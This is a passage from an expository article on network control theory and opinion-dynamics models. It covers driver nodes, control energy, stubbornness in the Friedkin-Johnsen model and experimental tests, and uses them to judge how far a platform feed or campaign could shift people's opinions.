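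The new term acts as a link from each node to itself, and a matching can include these self-links. Together they match all N nodes, so N − |M*| is zero and one signal is enough to control any network. Cowan and colleagues also prove this without matchings. They remove every link between nodes, send one signal to all the nodes and give each a different p_i. The nodes respond at different speeds, so the controller can steer them separately. Structural controllability requires only one choice of weights that works, so the result also holds for almost any weights when the removed links are restored.

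A hub with two followers shows how a single signal can do this. Suppose that in each round the quick follower gives a weight of 0.2 to their own current opinion and 0.8 to the hub's, while the slow follower uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Everyone starts at 0.5, and the controller, who can set only the hub's opinion, wants to bring the quick follower to 0.55 and the slow one to 0.45. Setting the hub to about 0.03 for one round moves the followers to 0.13 and 0.31. Setting it to about 0.66 for the next round brings them to 0.55 and 0.45. This works because the slow follower retains 60% of the first signal's effect in the second round, while the quick follower retains only 20%.

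The hub had to swing across most of the scale to move its followers 0.05 in opposite directions. If the followers had given weights of 0.40 and 0.44 to their own opinions, the hub's first opinion would have had to be about −3.8 to get the same result in two rounds, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. Cowan and colleagues themselves call the one-signal result "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks. They recommend asking whether a system is almost uncontrollable, meaning that control would require excessively large signals. Control energy measures how large the signals must be.

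The single signal must also go directly to enough nodes that every other node is downstream of at least one of them. In a star, the hub alone is enough, but a network with many separate groups, or with many people who listen to nobody, may need thousands of actuator nodes even though it needs only one driver node.

Two of the three people who wrote the original paper, Liu and Slotine, replied with two colleagues. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Individual dynamics induces symmetry in network controllability*, argue that the self-links in a real system need not be independent of one another. If they are all identical, the number of driver nodes is the same as with no self-links at all, because nodes that respond to a source at the same speed remain inseparable. For sparse networks with random weights they derive the formula

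N_D = N − min_w rank(Φ − wI)

where Φ is the matrix A with the self-links on its diagonal, I is the identity matrix, and w takes the value of each kind of self-link in turn. The most common value mainly determines the result. In a star, the formula gives the size of the largest group of followers who share the same self-link. With 1,000 followers, this means 1,000 signals if all have the same value, 100 if they divide evenly among ten values, and one if no two are alike.

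Differences in stubbornness do not always give people different self-links. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the pull of the starting opinions never changes, so it affects where the group would settle without a controller, but not which people a controller can separate. A person's self-link is (1 − θ_i)w_ii, where θ_i is their stubbornness and w_ii is the weight they give to their own current opinion. Two people with stubbornness of 0.2 and 0.6 who both have a w_ii of 0.5 have self-links of 0.4 and 0.2. If both have a w_ii of zero, both self-links are zero, whatever their stubbornness.

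So stubbornness reduces the count only when people also give weight to their own current opinions. Most people probably do, and hardly any two will have exactly the same self-link, so Cowan and colleagues' case fits better and one signal is formally enough. But this result is almost no guide to practical control, because among a million people very many have nearly identical self-links, and separating them would take far more extreme messages than the −3.8 in the example.

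### Driver nodes as a guide to whom to influence

Researchers have also used driver nodes for a more modest purpose, choosing the first people to persuade so that an opinion or product spreads as widely as possible. *Network Diffusion* (2024) explains that if driver nodes can control a whole network, they should also be good places to start. But these studies usually define driver nodes differently, as a minimum dominating set, the smallest group of people such that everyone else is directly linked to a member. They also assume that each member can control each of their contacts independently. For a star, the dominating set is the hub alone, whereas matching gives N − 1 people, so a driver count from one of these studies can't be compared with one from Liu and colleagues.

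In *Maximising Influence Spread in Complex Networks by Utilising Community-based Driver Nodes* (2022), Sadaf, Mathieson and colleagues simulated this approach on artificial networks and 22 real social networks. In their model, a person adopts an opinion once half of their contacts hold it. Choosing driver nodes from every community spread the opinion faster than choosing them from the network as a whole. In the artificial networks, the advantage was largest when more than half of all possible links existed. Large social networks are far sparser than that. On Slashdot, about one in 7,000 possible links exists.

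Czuba, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Applicability of the Minimal Dominating Set for Influence Maximisation in Multilayer Networks*, found a narrower benefit. They simulated people who belong to several social circles, such as family and work, and tested five common methods for choosing whom to persuade first. Restricting each method to members of a dominating set helped mainly when the campaign could start with many people, when people needed only a few contacts to agree before changing their minds, and when that change required influence from all their circles.

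Another approach is to rank the driver nodes that matching finds. Zhang, Garas and Schweitzer (2019), in *Control contribution identifies top driver nodes in complex networks*, multiply the probability that a node belongs to a smallest driver set by the largest share of the network that it can control. No node scored above 0.1 in any of their four networks (two artificial, one of citations and one of company ownership). None of these networks records opinions, but the result is a reason to doubt that a typical network can be controlled through one or two nodes.

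### Why the count says little about a feed

Counting driver nodes is useful when signals are scarce. An outsider with a small budget might want to know how few people they need to reach. A feed already reaches every user, including the silent readers who push the count up, and it can show each user something different. In the linear system, this gives B a separate column for every person. C then has rank N whatever the network looks like, so the system passes Kalman's test. The minimum number of signals therefore doesn't matter to the platform, whether it is one or 97% of the number of users.

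A feed has a signal for each user by design, which helps it keep opinions in place. Controllability only guarantees that a system can reach the chosen state, and the system may then drift away immediately. Cowan and colleagues point out that holding a set of values constant requires at least as many independent signals as there are values. A single signal might bring a million people to their targets for a moment, but keeping them there would take a million signals, which an outsider is unlikely to have.

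Most purposes don't require control over every opinion. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2014) show in *Target control of complex networks* that the number of driver nodes needed to control the whole network overestimates the number needed to control a chosen subset. Cremonini and Casamassima (2018) argue in *Controllability of Social Networks and the Strategic Use of Random Information* that structural controllability isn't always enough to steer a social network, because real controllers can't send whatever signal they like, and people may react against attempts to control them. They add that the best driver nodes may be celebrities who charge too much, so persuading many ordinary users could be cheaper. This matters less for the driver nodes that matching identifies, since they tend to have few links.

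The main problem in applying the count to a feed is that a real feed's signals are limited. In this theory, a signal can move its recipient by any amount, like the direct push in the Hegselmann-Krause model, and the limits on a real feed barely affect the result of Kalman's test. As long as every user gives the feed some weight, C has rank N, so the result is the same for a g of 0.001 as for a g of 0.5.

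## How much effort and knowledge control takes

Because Kalman's test doesn't account for the size of the signals, engineers also calculate control energy, the sum of the squares of all the signals sent before a deadline. For opinions, "energy" means effort. A controller also has to know which signals to send, and this depends on who influences whom and how readily each person changes their mind.

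### Control energy

Suppose that opinions change in rounds, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), with A, B and u as in the previous section. The least energy that reaches a target after T rounds is

E = dᵀG⁻¹d, where G = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + … + A^(T−1)BBᵀ(Aᵀ)^(T−1)

Here d lists the difference between each person's target and the opinion they would hold at the deadline without any signals, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. G, the controllability Gramian, adds up, round by round, how strongly signals affect people's opinions by the deadline. A direction is a pattern of changes, such as everyone moving up together. Moving opinions in a direction where G is large takes little energy. If G is zero in some direction, it has no inverse and the network fails Kalman's test. The network passes if G is tiny there but not zero, but moving opinions in that direction then takes enormous signals.

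*Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) illustrates this with a chain. In an opinion version of this example, everyone in the chain starts at 0.5. The controller can send signals only to person 1, who listens to nobody else and returns to 0.5 when the signal stops. Each later person gives half their weight to the person before them and half to their own starting opinion. A signal that moves person 1 by 0.20 moves person 2 by 0.10 one round later and person 3 by 0.05 the round after that.

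With three people, G has 1, 1/4 and 1/16 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so E = d₁² + 4d₂² + 16d₃². Moving person 3 takes 16 times as much energy as moving person 1 by the same amount. The energy needed to move the last person quadruples with each person added to the chain, so in a chain of ten it is about 260,000 times the energy needed to move the first.

### Energy with few driver nodes

A controller with few driver nodes, the nodes it acts on directly, has to rely on long chains of nodes to reach the rest of the network. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) reports that the energy needed for control grows exponentially with the length of the longest chain. It also reports that most of the real networks tested were structurally controllable but needed enormous energy. Adding signals along the chains reduces the energy needed.

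Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks*, estimate the energy for the most difficult direction in a network of N people with N_D driver nodes:

E_max ~ e^(N/N_D)

The energy calculations assume that influence is equally strong in both directions along each link and that the network returns to rest without signals. With one driver node, the energy needed to move opinions in different directions in the same network varied by more than a hundred orders of magnitude. If every person is a driver node, the highest energy needed grows more slowly than the number of people.

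Pasqualetti and colleagues also derive a minimum number of driver nodes for a given energy. One of their examples is a ring in which each person gives a third of their weight to their own opinion and a third to each neighbour's. Suppose the controller wants to be able to reach every target at a distance of 1, which could mean moving 100 people by 0.1 each. It must send signals to at least 16% of the people if it has an energy of 100, and to at least 6.8% even with an energy of 1,000,000.

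Short deadlines also raise the energy needed. *Controlling complex networks* (Yan, Ren and colleagues, 2012) studied a 20-node network with one driver node. When time was short, the highest energy fell with roughly the 36th power of the time available, so halving the deadline would multiply that energy by almost 70 billion. Choosing a hub as the driver node doesn't generally reduce the energy needed for full control.

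Some changes in opinion still take little energy, though. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that in the DeGroot model, any driver node can shift everyone's opinion in the same direction with energy that approaches zero, given unlimited time. Patterns that averaging quickly erases, such as close contacts moving in opposite directions, take a lot of energy.

### Opinions between 0 and 1

The energy formula allows opinions and signals of any size. But in the chain, person 1's opinion cannot go above 1, so person 3's cannot go above 0.625 and person 10's cannot go above 0.501, no matter how much energy the controller uses.

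This limit can also rule out small changes. A person who receives no signal moves only in the direction their contacts pull them. If the contacts pull them upwards and the target is slightly lower, the controller must first push the contacts down far enough to reverse the pull, and then bring the contacts to their own targets. *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control* (Sun and Motter, 2013) proves that if at least one node receives no signal, almost every starting point requires such detours to reach some nearby targets. In random networks of 100 nodes with 15 driver nodes, the paths to targets only 0.01 away were about 100,000 long, too long for opinions confined to a scale from 0 to 1.

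Sun and Motter also tried to calculate the required signals by computer. The calculations failed until about 20% of the nodes were driver nodes, although one was enough in theory, and more precise arithmetic would have helped little. Their networks included negative weights, so the 20% threshold may not apply to people who average opinions.

A feed sends everyone a signal, so it avoids long chains and detours, but its signals are small. If a person has no stubbornness and gives no weight to their own current opinion, their next opinion is (1 − g)m + gp, where m is their contacts' average opinion, p is the opinion in the posts the feed adds, and g is the feed's weight. With m at 0.5 and g at 0.1, even the most extreme posts can only hold this person between 0.45 and 0.55. With g at 0.001, the range is 0.4995 to 0.5005. Two such people with the same contacts can never be more than g apart.

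### Controlling a subset or the average

Control takes less energy if only some opinions matter. In target control, only the chosen people must reach their targets, so the energy formula uses only their rows and columns of G. Output control extends this to any combination of opinions, such as the average. For the average, the least energy is n² times the square of the desired shift, divided by the sum of all the entries in G, where n is the number of people.

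The table applies this to the chain, with a desired shift of 0.05 and enough rounds for signals to reach everyone.

| Goal | Energy, 3 people | Energy, 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Move everyone by 0.05 | 0.053 | 874 |
| Move only the last person by 0.05 | 0.040 | 655 |
| Move the average by 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.19 |

A signal to person 1 can be at most 0.5 in either direction, so ten rounds of signals can have a total energy of at most 2.5. In the chain of ten, this limit rules out the first two goals but not the third. The lowest-energy way to move the average shifts person 1 by 0.375 and person 5 by only about 0.001. This would help someone who wants a higher average, but it would hardly affect the median and so would rarely change a vote.

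*Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino, 2016) found that the worst-case energy needed for control falls exponentially as the share of people with targets falls. In a three-node example, setting a target for one node instead of all three reduced the energy from 382 to 66.3. The paper's larger simulations sent signals to about half the nodes, and the savings were greatest in sparse networks with large hubs. The review *Controlling network dynamics* (2020) reports savings of several orders of magnitude, which vary with the choice of targets.

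Gao and colleagues showed that target control can need fewer driver nodes. They also prove that one node in a directed tree can control a set of targets if each is a different number of links away from it. For example, it could steer a follower and that follower's follower separately. For other networks, they offer an approximate method of choosing driver nodes. *Target control of linear directed networks based on the path cover problem* (Someya, Akutsu and Nacher, 2024) points out that such methods don't guarantee the smallest set of driver nodes, and proposes a different algorithm.

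### Signals to a few people at a time

Most energy calculations fix the driver nodes in advance, but a campaign can choose different people each round. In *Controllability of Network Opinion in Erdős-Rényi Graphs Using Sparse Control Inputs*, Joseph, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2020) study a manipulator, such as a company with a limited number of free samples, that can influence only s of N people per round. Any two people in the network are linked with probability p, and everyone updates their opinion by a DeGroot-type rule that gives no weight to their own current opinion.

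If the manipulator can eventually reach everyone, the network is controllable when s signals are enough to create all the differences in opinion that averaging cannot. For example, if two people compute the same average, the manipulator must send at least one of them a signal in the last round to make their opinions differ.

For networks in which influence runs both ways, Joseph and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at least

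1 − C exp(−c(pN)^(1/32))

provided that p lies between 1/(N − s) and 1 − 1/(N − s). C and c are positive constants whose values they don't give. The bound approaches 1 as the network grows, but very slowly, because the 1/32 power of a million is only about 1.5. It therefore gives no usable number for a platform. The simulations are more informative. With p = 0.2, control was almost certain in networks of more than about 30 people. In networks with hubs, which are more like real social networks, the probability fell as the number of people grew.

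The result also puts no limit on the size of a signal or on how far opinions may go outside the scale. Reaching the target may take as many rounds as there are people. The result shows that sending signals to a few people at a time need not prevent control in principle, but not that such a campaign could succeed in practice.

### Knowing only the statistics of the network

All these calculations require knowing the influence matrix. Watching a few people is a poor way to fill gaps in a controller's knowledge, because the 2015 paper by Yan and colleagues shows that the directions that are hardest to control through a set of people are also the hardest to observe through them. A platform can observe every user's clicks and replies, but not their opinions.

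Controlling the average opinion may require much less knowledge. *Optimal interventions in opinion dynamics on large-scale, time-varying, random networks* (Cianfanelli, Como and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a planner knows how many people have each combination of audience size, number of contacts, stubbornness, starting opinion and cost of influence, but not who is linked to whom. The planner can choose people by these characteristics and temporarily change their starting opinions to values between 0 and 1. Opinions follow the Friedkin-Johnsen model, and the network is redrawn at random every round with the same audience sizes and numbers of contacts.

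The expected average then follows a single equation, however many people there are. Suppose that the planner raises one person's starting opinion by Δ for one round. If this happens k rounds before the deadline, their formula implies that the average at the deadline rises by

(Δ/N) × θ_i × (a_i/ā) × (1 − θ̄) × (1 − θ̃)^(k−1)

where a_i is the person's audience, ā the average audience, θ̄ the average stubbornness and θ̃ the average stubbornness weighted by audience. In the final round the effect is just (Δ/N) × θ_i, because nobody has time to pass it on.

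If everyone's stubbornness is 0.2, changing someone with 100 times the average audience has 80 times as much effect one round before the deadline as in the final round, and 33 times as much five rounds before the deadline. Hubs are therefore good early targets for moving the average. The number of people someone listens to makes no difference.

Stubbornness increases the effect here because the planner changes the opinion people keep returning to. Stubbornness would weaken the effect of a feed that adds posts, because the feed leaves that opinion unchanged.

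The formula is exact only for networks that are redrawn every round, which prevents lasting communities from forming. Cianfanelli and colleagues also tested the method on a fixed network of 64 people, where it did about as well as a plan calculated from the full network. Both scored about 0.70, measured as the average of the group's mean opinions in rounds 5 and 10. But everyone in that network had an audience of three or seven people, so the test is weak evidence about networks with hubs or separate communities.

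### Estimating susceptibility during the intervention

A planner might know the network but not how people respond to its influence. *On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics* (Paul, Cruz Juarez and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. In its model, the planner knows the influence matrix, observes everyone's opinion and wants to bring everyone to the same target. The planner doesn't know h_i, person i's susceptibility to the planner, which differs from the susceptibility λ in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Before people influence one another, an effort of u_i moves person i's opinion a fraction h_i × u_i of the way to the target. This fraction must stay between 0 and 1, which keeps all opinions on the scale.

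If the planner knows every h_i and has enough rounds, a total effort of C guarantees that

largest remaining distance ≤ largest starting distance × e^(−C/S)

where S is the sum of 1/h_i over all people. With 1,000 people who each have a susceptibility of 0.1, halving the largest distance takes an effort of about 6,900. If half of them have a susceptibility of 0.01 instead, it takes about 38,000. Bringing everyone close to the target is expensive mainly because of the people who respond least.

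When the planner doesn't know the h_i, the algorithm alternates between learning them and steering opinions. While learning, it predicts everyone's next opinion, compares the predictions with what happens and corrects its estimates. This works only while everyone is some distance from the target, since influence has no visible effect on a person who already agrees. The algorithm therefore stops learning as the group approaches the target, and some error in the estimates remains.

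The planner can still reach the target without accurate estimates of people's susceptibilities, as long as every h_i × u_i stays between 0 and 1, but doing so takes more time or effort. In simulations with the same budget and deadline, planners who knew the susceptibilities brought people closer to the target than planners who had to estimate them.

Even a weak influence can eventually bring everyone to the target in this model, as in the DeGroot model, because people are not permanently attached to their original opinions. They hold on to their earlier opinions while they influence one another, but the opinions they reach become their starting opinions for the next round.

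## How stubbornness limits a feed's influence

If people stay even slightly attached to their starting opinions, a persistent feed moves them only part of the way to its target. Adding a feed to the Friedkin-Johnsen model shows how far:

x_i(t+1) = θ s_i + g u + (1 − θ − g) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

The feed's added posts all express the opinion u. People give these posts weight g, which they take from the weight they give one another. Suppose first that θ, g and u are the same for everyone.

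### The long-run solution

Write c for the remaining weight, 1 − θ − g. The long-run opinions follow in four steps:

1. Opinions stop changing when x_i = θ s_i + g u + c Σ_j w_ij x_j for every person.
2. Each x_j on the right side obeys the same equation, so it can be replaced by its own right side, again and again. This gives a sum of direct effects, effects that pass through one contact (multiplied by c), effects that pass through two contacts (multiplied by c²), and so on.
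3. The feed contributes g u to every person. Averaging a number that is the same for everyone doesn't change it, so the feed's effects add up to g u (1 + c + c² + …) = g u/(1 − c) = g u/(θ + g).
4. The starting opinions differ between people, so averaging mixes them, but their weights add up in the same way, to θ/(θ + g).

The result is

x_i = [g/(θ + g)] u + [θ/(θ + g)] r_i

where r_i is a weighted average of everyone's starting opinions. The network affects r_i, but it has no effect on the feed's share of the final opinion, g/(θ + g). Contacts neither dilute nor strengthen the feed's influence, because they have all absorbed the same amount of it.

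In the three-person network from the first section, with θ = 0.2, the long-run opinions without a feed are 0.276, 0.365 and 0.576. If all three people see posts at 1.0 with a feed weight of 0.01, the opinions become 0.306, 0.393 and 0.604. (In the earlier example, the feed also took some weight from the starting opinions. With a small g, this makes almost no difference.)

*Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) solves a more general version in which each user has their own weights and sees different posts. If users have the same weights and only the posts differ, the feed's share stays at g/(θ + g), and u becomes a weighted average of the posts' opinions. Personalizing posts therefore doesn't increase the feed's share in this model, although it could if people ignored opinions far from their own.

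The same fraction appears in a model of a single reader. In Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, the reader's new opinion is a weighted average of their prejudice (weight α), their current opinion (β) and the latest article (γ). Articles are either for (+1) or against (−1). The feed recommends the side with the higher click rate, except for a fraction ε of the time, when it recommends the other side. If the feeds of two identical readers settle on opposite sides, the readers' opinions end up, on average, 2γ/(α + γ) × (1 − 2ε) apart. β slows the change but doesn't affect where it ends.

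### What a feed weight of 0.01 can do

After t rounds, the feed's share is g/(θ + g) × [1 − (1 − θ − g)^t]. For g = 0.01, this gives the following values:

| Stubbornness, θ | Feed's share after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Long run | Rounds to reach half the long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 6.3% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 6 |
| 0.05 | 7.7% | 16.6% | 16.7% | 11 |
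| 0.01 | 9.1% | 43.4% | 50% | 34 |
| 0 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100% | 69 |

If everyone starts at 0.5 and the posts are at 1.0, the group ends at 0.524 with a stubbornness of 0.2, at 0.75 with 0.01, and at 1.0 with none.

The share depends only on the ratio of θ to g, so a percentage error in either has a similar effect. But when θ is close to zero, even a tiny absolute error in it can change the share a lot. Values of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 give long-run shares of 100%, 50% and 33%, while values of 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21 give 5.0%, 4.8% and 4.5%. An analyst who can measure θ only to within 0.01 can estimate the share well for a stubborn population but hardly at all for a very open one.

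Short experiments don't solve this problem. After ten rounds, the feed's share is 9.1% with a stubbornness of 0.01 and 9.6% with none, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. Data on opinions are also often coarse. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) considers data in which people report only whether their opinion is above a threshold, such as 0.5. A person who moves from 0.55 to 0.75 then gives the same answer as before. A platform can vary g and observe the effect, but it can't set θ. Both weights must also refer to rounds of the same length, so a θ from a ten-minute discussion can't be used directly with a g for a day of scrolling.

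If stubbornness (θ) is zero, the model gives the DeGroot result, in which a single unchanging source that reaches everyone eventually gains complete control. The feed weight (g) affects only the speed. Halving the distance between people's opinions and the feed's position takes about 693 rounds with a feed weight of 0.001 and one round with a weight of 0.5. Total control by a feed in a simulation without stubbornness therefore follows from the model's assumptions, and the useful result is how long the change takes.

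### When stubbornness differs between people

The network does affect the feed's share if some people are more stubborn than others. Suppose half the population has no stubbornness and the other half has a stubbornness of 0.2, with g = 0.01 for everyone. The table shows the feed's long-run share for different fractions of contact weight that people give to the half they are not in.

| Weight given to the other half | Share among people with θ = 0 | Share among people with θ = 0.2 | Average share |
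|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (fully mixed) | 10.0% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 16.4% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| 1% | 53.5% | 6.5% | 30.0% |
| None | 100% | 4.8% | 52.4% |

Stubborn people keep reintroducing their starting opinions, which protects even their contacts who aren't stubborn from the feed's influence. The average stubbornness (here 0.1) is enough to estimate that influence correctly in a fully mixed population, but the estimate can be off by a factor of nearly six if the population is divided.

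A feed can gain total control only over a group whose members have no stubbornness and listen to nobody outside the group. Gentil and Bhaya (2026), in *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks*, prove that the Friedkin-Johnsen model has a lasting pull towards starting opinions unless such a group exists. If everybody can influence everybody else through some chain of contacts, one slightly stubborn person is enough to rule out such a group, though the protection that person provides may be very weak.

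An analyst may be able to account for these differences using rates of contact between groups, without a full map of the network. *On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs* (Wang, Xing and Johansson, 2024) studies random networks in which one community is partly stubborn and everyone else is not stubborn at all. As the network grows, the final opinions approach those calculated from link probabilities instead of the actual links, provided that the stubborn people have enough links to the others. The model has no feed, and everyone's final opinion falls within the range of the stubborn community's starting opinions.

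Stubbornness also determines whose starting opinions count. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (Theologis, Terzi and colleagues, 2026) considers a planner who can set everyone's stubbornness and wants the highest possible average opinion. With exact knowledge, the planner would make the person with the highest opinion fully stubborn and everyone else fully open, so that this person's starting opinion receives all the weight in the final average. This plan can fail if the planner is wrong about that person. Suppose three people seem to hold opinions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but one of them may really be at 0, and the planner doesn't know which. If the planner relies on the first person, the average could be 0. The paper's method spreads the weight over all three and guarantees an average of at least 0.53.

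### People who never change their minds

Fully stubborn users, who might be party officials, committed activists or media outlets, limit a feed's influence even if everyone else is completely open. If each open user gives a weight of z to fully stubborn contacts, the feed's long-run share among open users is g/(z + g). Here z has the same effect as θ did before. With z = 0.05 and g = 0.01, the share is 16.7%.

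The feed partly controls z, unlike people's own stubbornness. If the feed hid half of the stubborn people's posts and their weight went to other users, z would fall to 0.025 and the feed's share would rise to 28.6%. Hiding stubborn people's posts can thus make the posts the feed adds more effective, even if it adds no more of them.

Mauro Mobilia introduced fully stubborn people into the voter model in 2003. Yildiz, Ozdaglar and Acemoglu later studied where to place stubborn people for the most influence when opinions are yes or no and a rival's are already in place, according to *Optimal Investment Strategies for Competing Camps in a Social Network* (Dhamal, Ben-Ameur and colleagues, 2017).

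Stubborn people who disagree with one another also make it harder to measure a feed's effect. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010), Acemoglu, Como and colleagues model people who meet in random pairs and move towards the opinion of the person they meet. If fully stubborn people hold different opinions, everyone else's opinions keep fluctuating, although their long-run averages settle. An analyst who compares opinions on two dates could mistake these fluctuations for the effect of a feed.

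The paper also identifies networks in which the stubborn people affect most of the others about equally. This happens in large networks when influence spreads through the population much faster than people encounter the stubborn minority. A single value of z is then a reasonable approximation, even though individuals may still disagree at any moment.

People can be stubborn in another sense, by paying less attention to each new post as they get older or more experienced. Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, show that this kind of stubbornness need not limit how far a persistent source can eventually move someone's opinion. In one version of their model, a person's opinion is the average of all the posts they have ever seen. Someone who has read 1,000 posts averaging 0.4 and then sees only posts at 1.0 needs another 1,000 to reach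 0.7, and 2,000 more to reach 0.85. Their opinion moves more and more slowly but still approaches 1.0.

Hunter and Zaman prove that, if attention doesn't fade too quickly, the expected final opinions depend only on the network and the fully stubborn people. Starting opinions have a lasting influence only if attention fades so fast that all future posts together have a limited effect. A survey of older people would therefore be evidence of a high θ only if it showed that they return to their earlier opinions, not just that they change their minds more slowly.

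Hunter and Zaman estimated the effect of adding one stubborn account, using Twitter data on about 105,000 users who discussed Brexit and 40,000 who discussed the Gilets Jaunes protests in France. They classified users with very one-sided tweets as fully stubborn and calculated where everyone else's opinions would settle. They then added an account that always expressed the opinion 1, posted at an average rate and had 100 carefully chosen followers. It moved 1,197 more users' opinions above 0.5 in the Brexit network and 403 in the French one, or about 1.5% and 1% of the users who were not fully stubborn.

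These are calculated long-run effects, and they assume that the chosen users would follow the account. They also assume that each user is either fully stubborn or has no attachment to a starting opinion, which probably makes the effects too large. A feed's influence could still exceed these figures, because a feed can reach everyone without having to win followers.

### Starting opinions that drift

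The limit of g/(θ + g) holds only if people's starting opinions never change. After years of exposure, though, people may come to see their new opinions as their own. *A Two Phase Investment Game for Competitive Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2018) models this as a two-phase campaign in which the final opinions of the first phase become the starting opinions of the second. A campaigner has to decide how much of its budget to spend early, because early gains carry over.

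A small influence adds up over many phases. Suppose a group starts in agreement, with θ = 0.2 and g = 0.01. Each phase closes 4.8% of the remaining distance to the feed's opinion, so the group moves halfway to that opinion after about 14 phases, and the feed's influence has no limit in the long run.

Starting opinions could also drift a little in every round:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + δ x_i(t)

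where δ is the rate of drift. If δ is 0.01, the same group's distance from the feed's opinion halves about every 1,500 rounds, or roughly every four years if a round is a day. If δ is 0.001, it takes 40 years. The fixed limit is therefore a good guide to an election campaign but perhaps a poor one to the effect of a feed on a generation. Estimates for long periods need a value for δ as well as θ.

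Drift can lead people to agree even without a feed. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) derives conditions under which people who would keep disagreeing about any single issue come to agree over a series of issues.

But people can also become more resistant, as in the repeated votes modelled by Wang and colleagues. Opinions in that model always settle, though the proof that everyone ends up agreeing applies only if people will tolerate a median vote that differs from their own opinion by up to half the initial range of opinions. If starting opinions run from 0 to 1, people must accept a result up to 0.5 away from their own.

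### Rival sources

People also watch television, use other platforms and hear from campaigns on the other side. If a rival source has a weight of h in everyone's updates, the feed's long-run share falls to g/(θ + g + h). For g = 0.01, this gives:

| Stubbornness, θ | No rival | Rival with h = 0.01 | Rivals with a total h of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 33% | 8.3% |
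| 0 | 100% | 50% | 9.1% |

Rivals make the most difference when stubbornness (θ) is low. They also make the estimate less sensitive to θ. With a total h of 0.1, raising θ from 0 to 0.01 changes the feed's share by less than one percentage point. Rivals reduce the feed's share even when they agree with it, but the average opinion moves further if they agree.

Dhamal and colleagues model the contest as a zero-sum game over the average opinion, in which two camps divide their budgets among the members of a network. They also consider diminishing returns, where each additional advertisement has less effect on the same person. In a feed, doubling the number of added posts would then less than double g, so extrapolating linearly from a small number of posts would overestimate the effect of a large number.

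Gentil and Bhaya's August 2026 paper studies outside players who react to one another in every round. Each player has a target for everyone's opinion and chooses how hard to push by weighing the expected distance from that target in the next round against the effort required. For any set of opinions, there is exactly one combination of efforts in which no player would want to change only their own.

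In the paper's three-person example, two players with different targets end up with a combined cost 16.8% higher than if they had coordinated. This cost includes effort and distance from each player's target, so a 16.8% higher cost doesn't mean that opinions move 16.8% less. The people in the example have no stubbornness, so it doesn't show how much competition would matter in a stubborn population.

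In a related example, a disagreement between the players about person 1's opinion shifts the group about 9% more than an equal disagreement about person 2's, although person 2 has the most weight in the group's consensus, nearly twice as much as person 1. The shift depends on how much the players reach each person, as well as on the network.

Competition can also prevent opinions from settling. In another example, three players push everyone equally, and each responds to what the others did in the previous round. If the penalty on effort is small enough, they keep overcorrecting, and opinions swing further and further. If the players take turns and respond to one another's latest moves, opinions settle however small the penalty is. The swings can keep growing because the equations put no limits on opinions or signals. On a scale from 0 to 1, they would have to stop growing at some point.

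## Measuring stubbornness and testing the models on people

A feed's influence is limited to g/(θ + g) only if people keep returning to their starting opinions, and calculating the limit requires a value for θ. Researchers have tested that assumption most carefully in small discussion groups, where they can ask everyone for an opinion before and after the discussion. Platforms have data on far more people, but those data make it harder to tell why someone's opinion changed.

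### Discussions in small groups

Friedkin and Johnsen's standard experiment uses questions without a right answer. For example, participants imagine that they have inherited some money and can buy either secure investments with a low return or risky ones that might pay far more. They say how confident of success they would need to be, from 0 to 100%, to take the risk. Everyone answers in private, the group talks until opinions settle, and everyone answers again. Each person then divides 100 units of influence among the group's members, including themselves, to show how much each one affected their answer.

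These units supply the whole influence matrix. The share each person gives themselves serves as both the weight on their own current opinion (w_ii) and their stubbornness (θ_i). The researchers can then calculate the final opinions from the starting ones without fitting any parameters.

Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, ran this experiment with 30 groups of four students, who each discussed 15 issues. The correlation between predicted and actual final opinions was 0.872. People whose opinions hardly change are easy to predict, so predicting the changes in opinion is a harder test, but the correlation there was still 0.811. However, participants reported their influence weights after the discussion, when they already knew how much their opinions had changed, so the weights may partly describe the outcome instead of explaining it.

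The average self-weight was 0.64, which in this model is also the average θ. People may be slightly less stubborn than that, since the study's regression implies that, apart from a small drift towards the middle of the scale, they moved about 16% further than the model predicted. If a round of discussion were comparable to a round of scrolling, a feed weight of 0.01 would give a feed a long-run share of only 1.5% with a θ of 0.64.

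The discussions behind this average differed widely. Of the 450 discussions, 37% ended in disagreement, 32% in agreement on one member's starting opinion, and 31% in a compromise that no member had started with. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a group can agree exactly on such a compromise only if none of its members is at all stubborn. So in nearly a third of the discussions, either everyone became completely open to the others' opinions, or some people accepted a compromise they didn't fully believe in. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers put some groups under strong pressure to agree.

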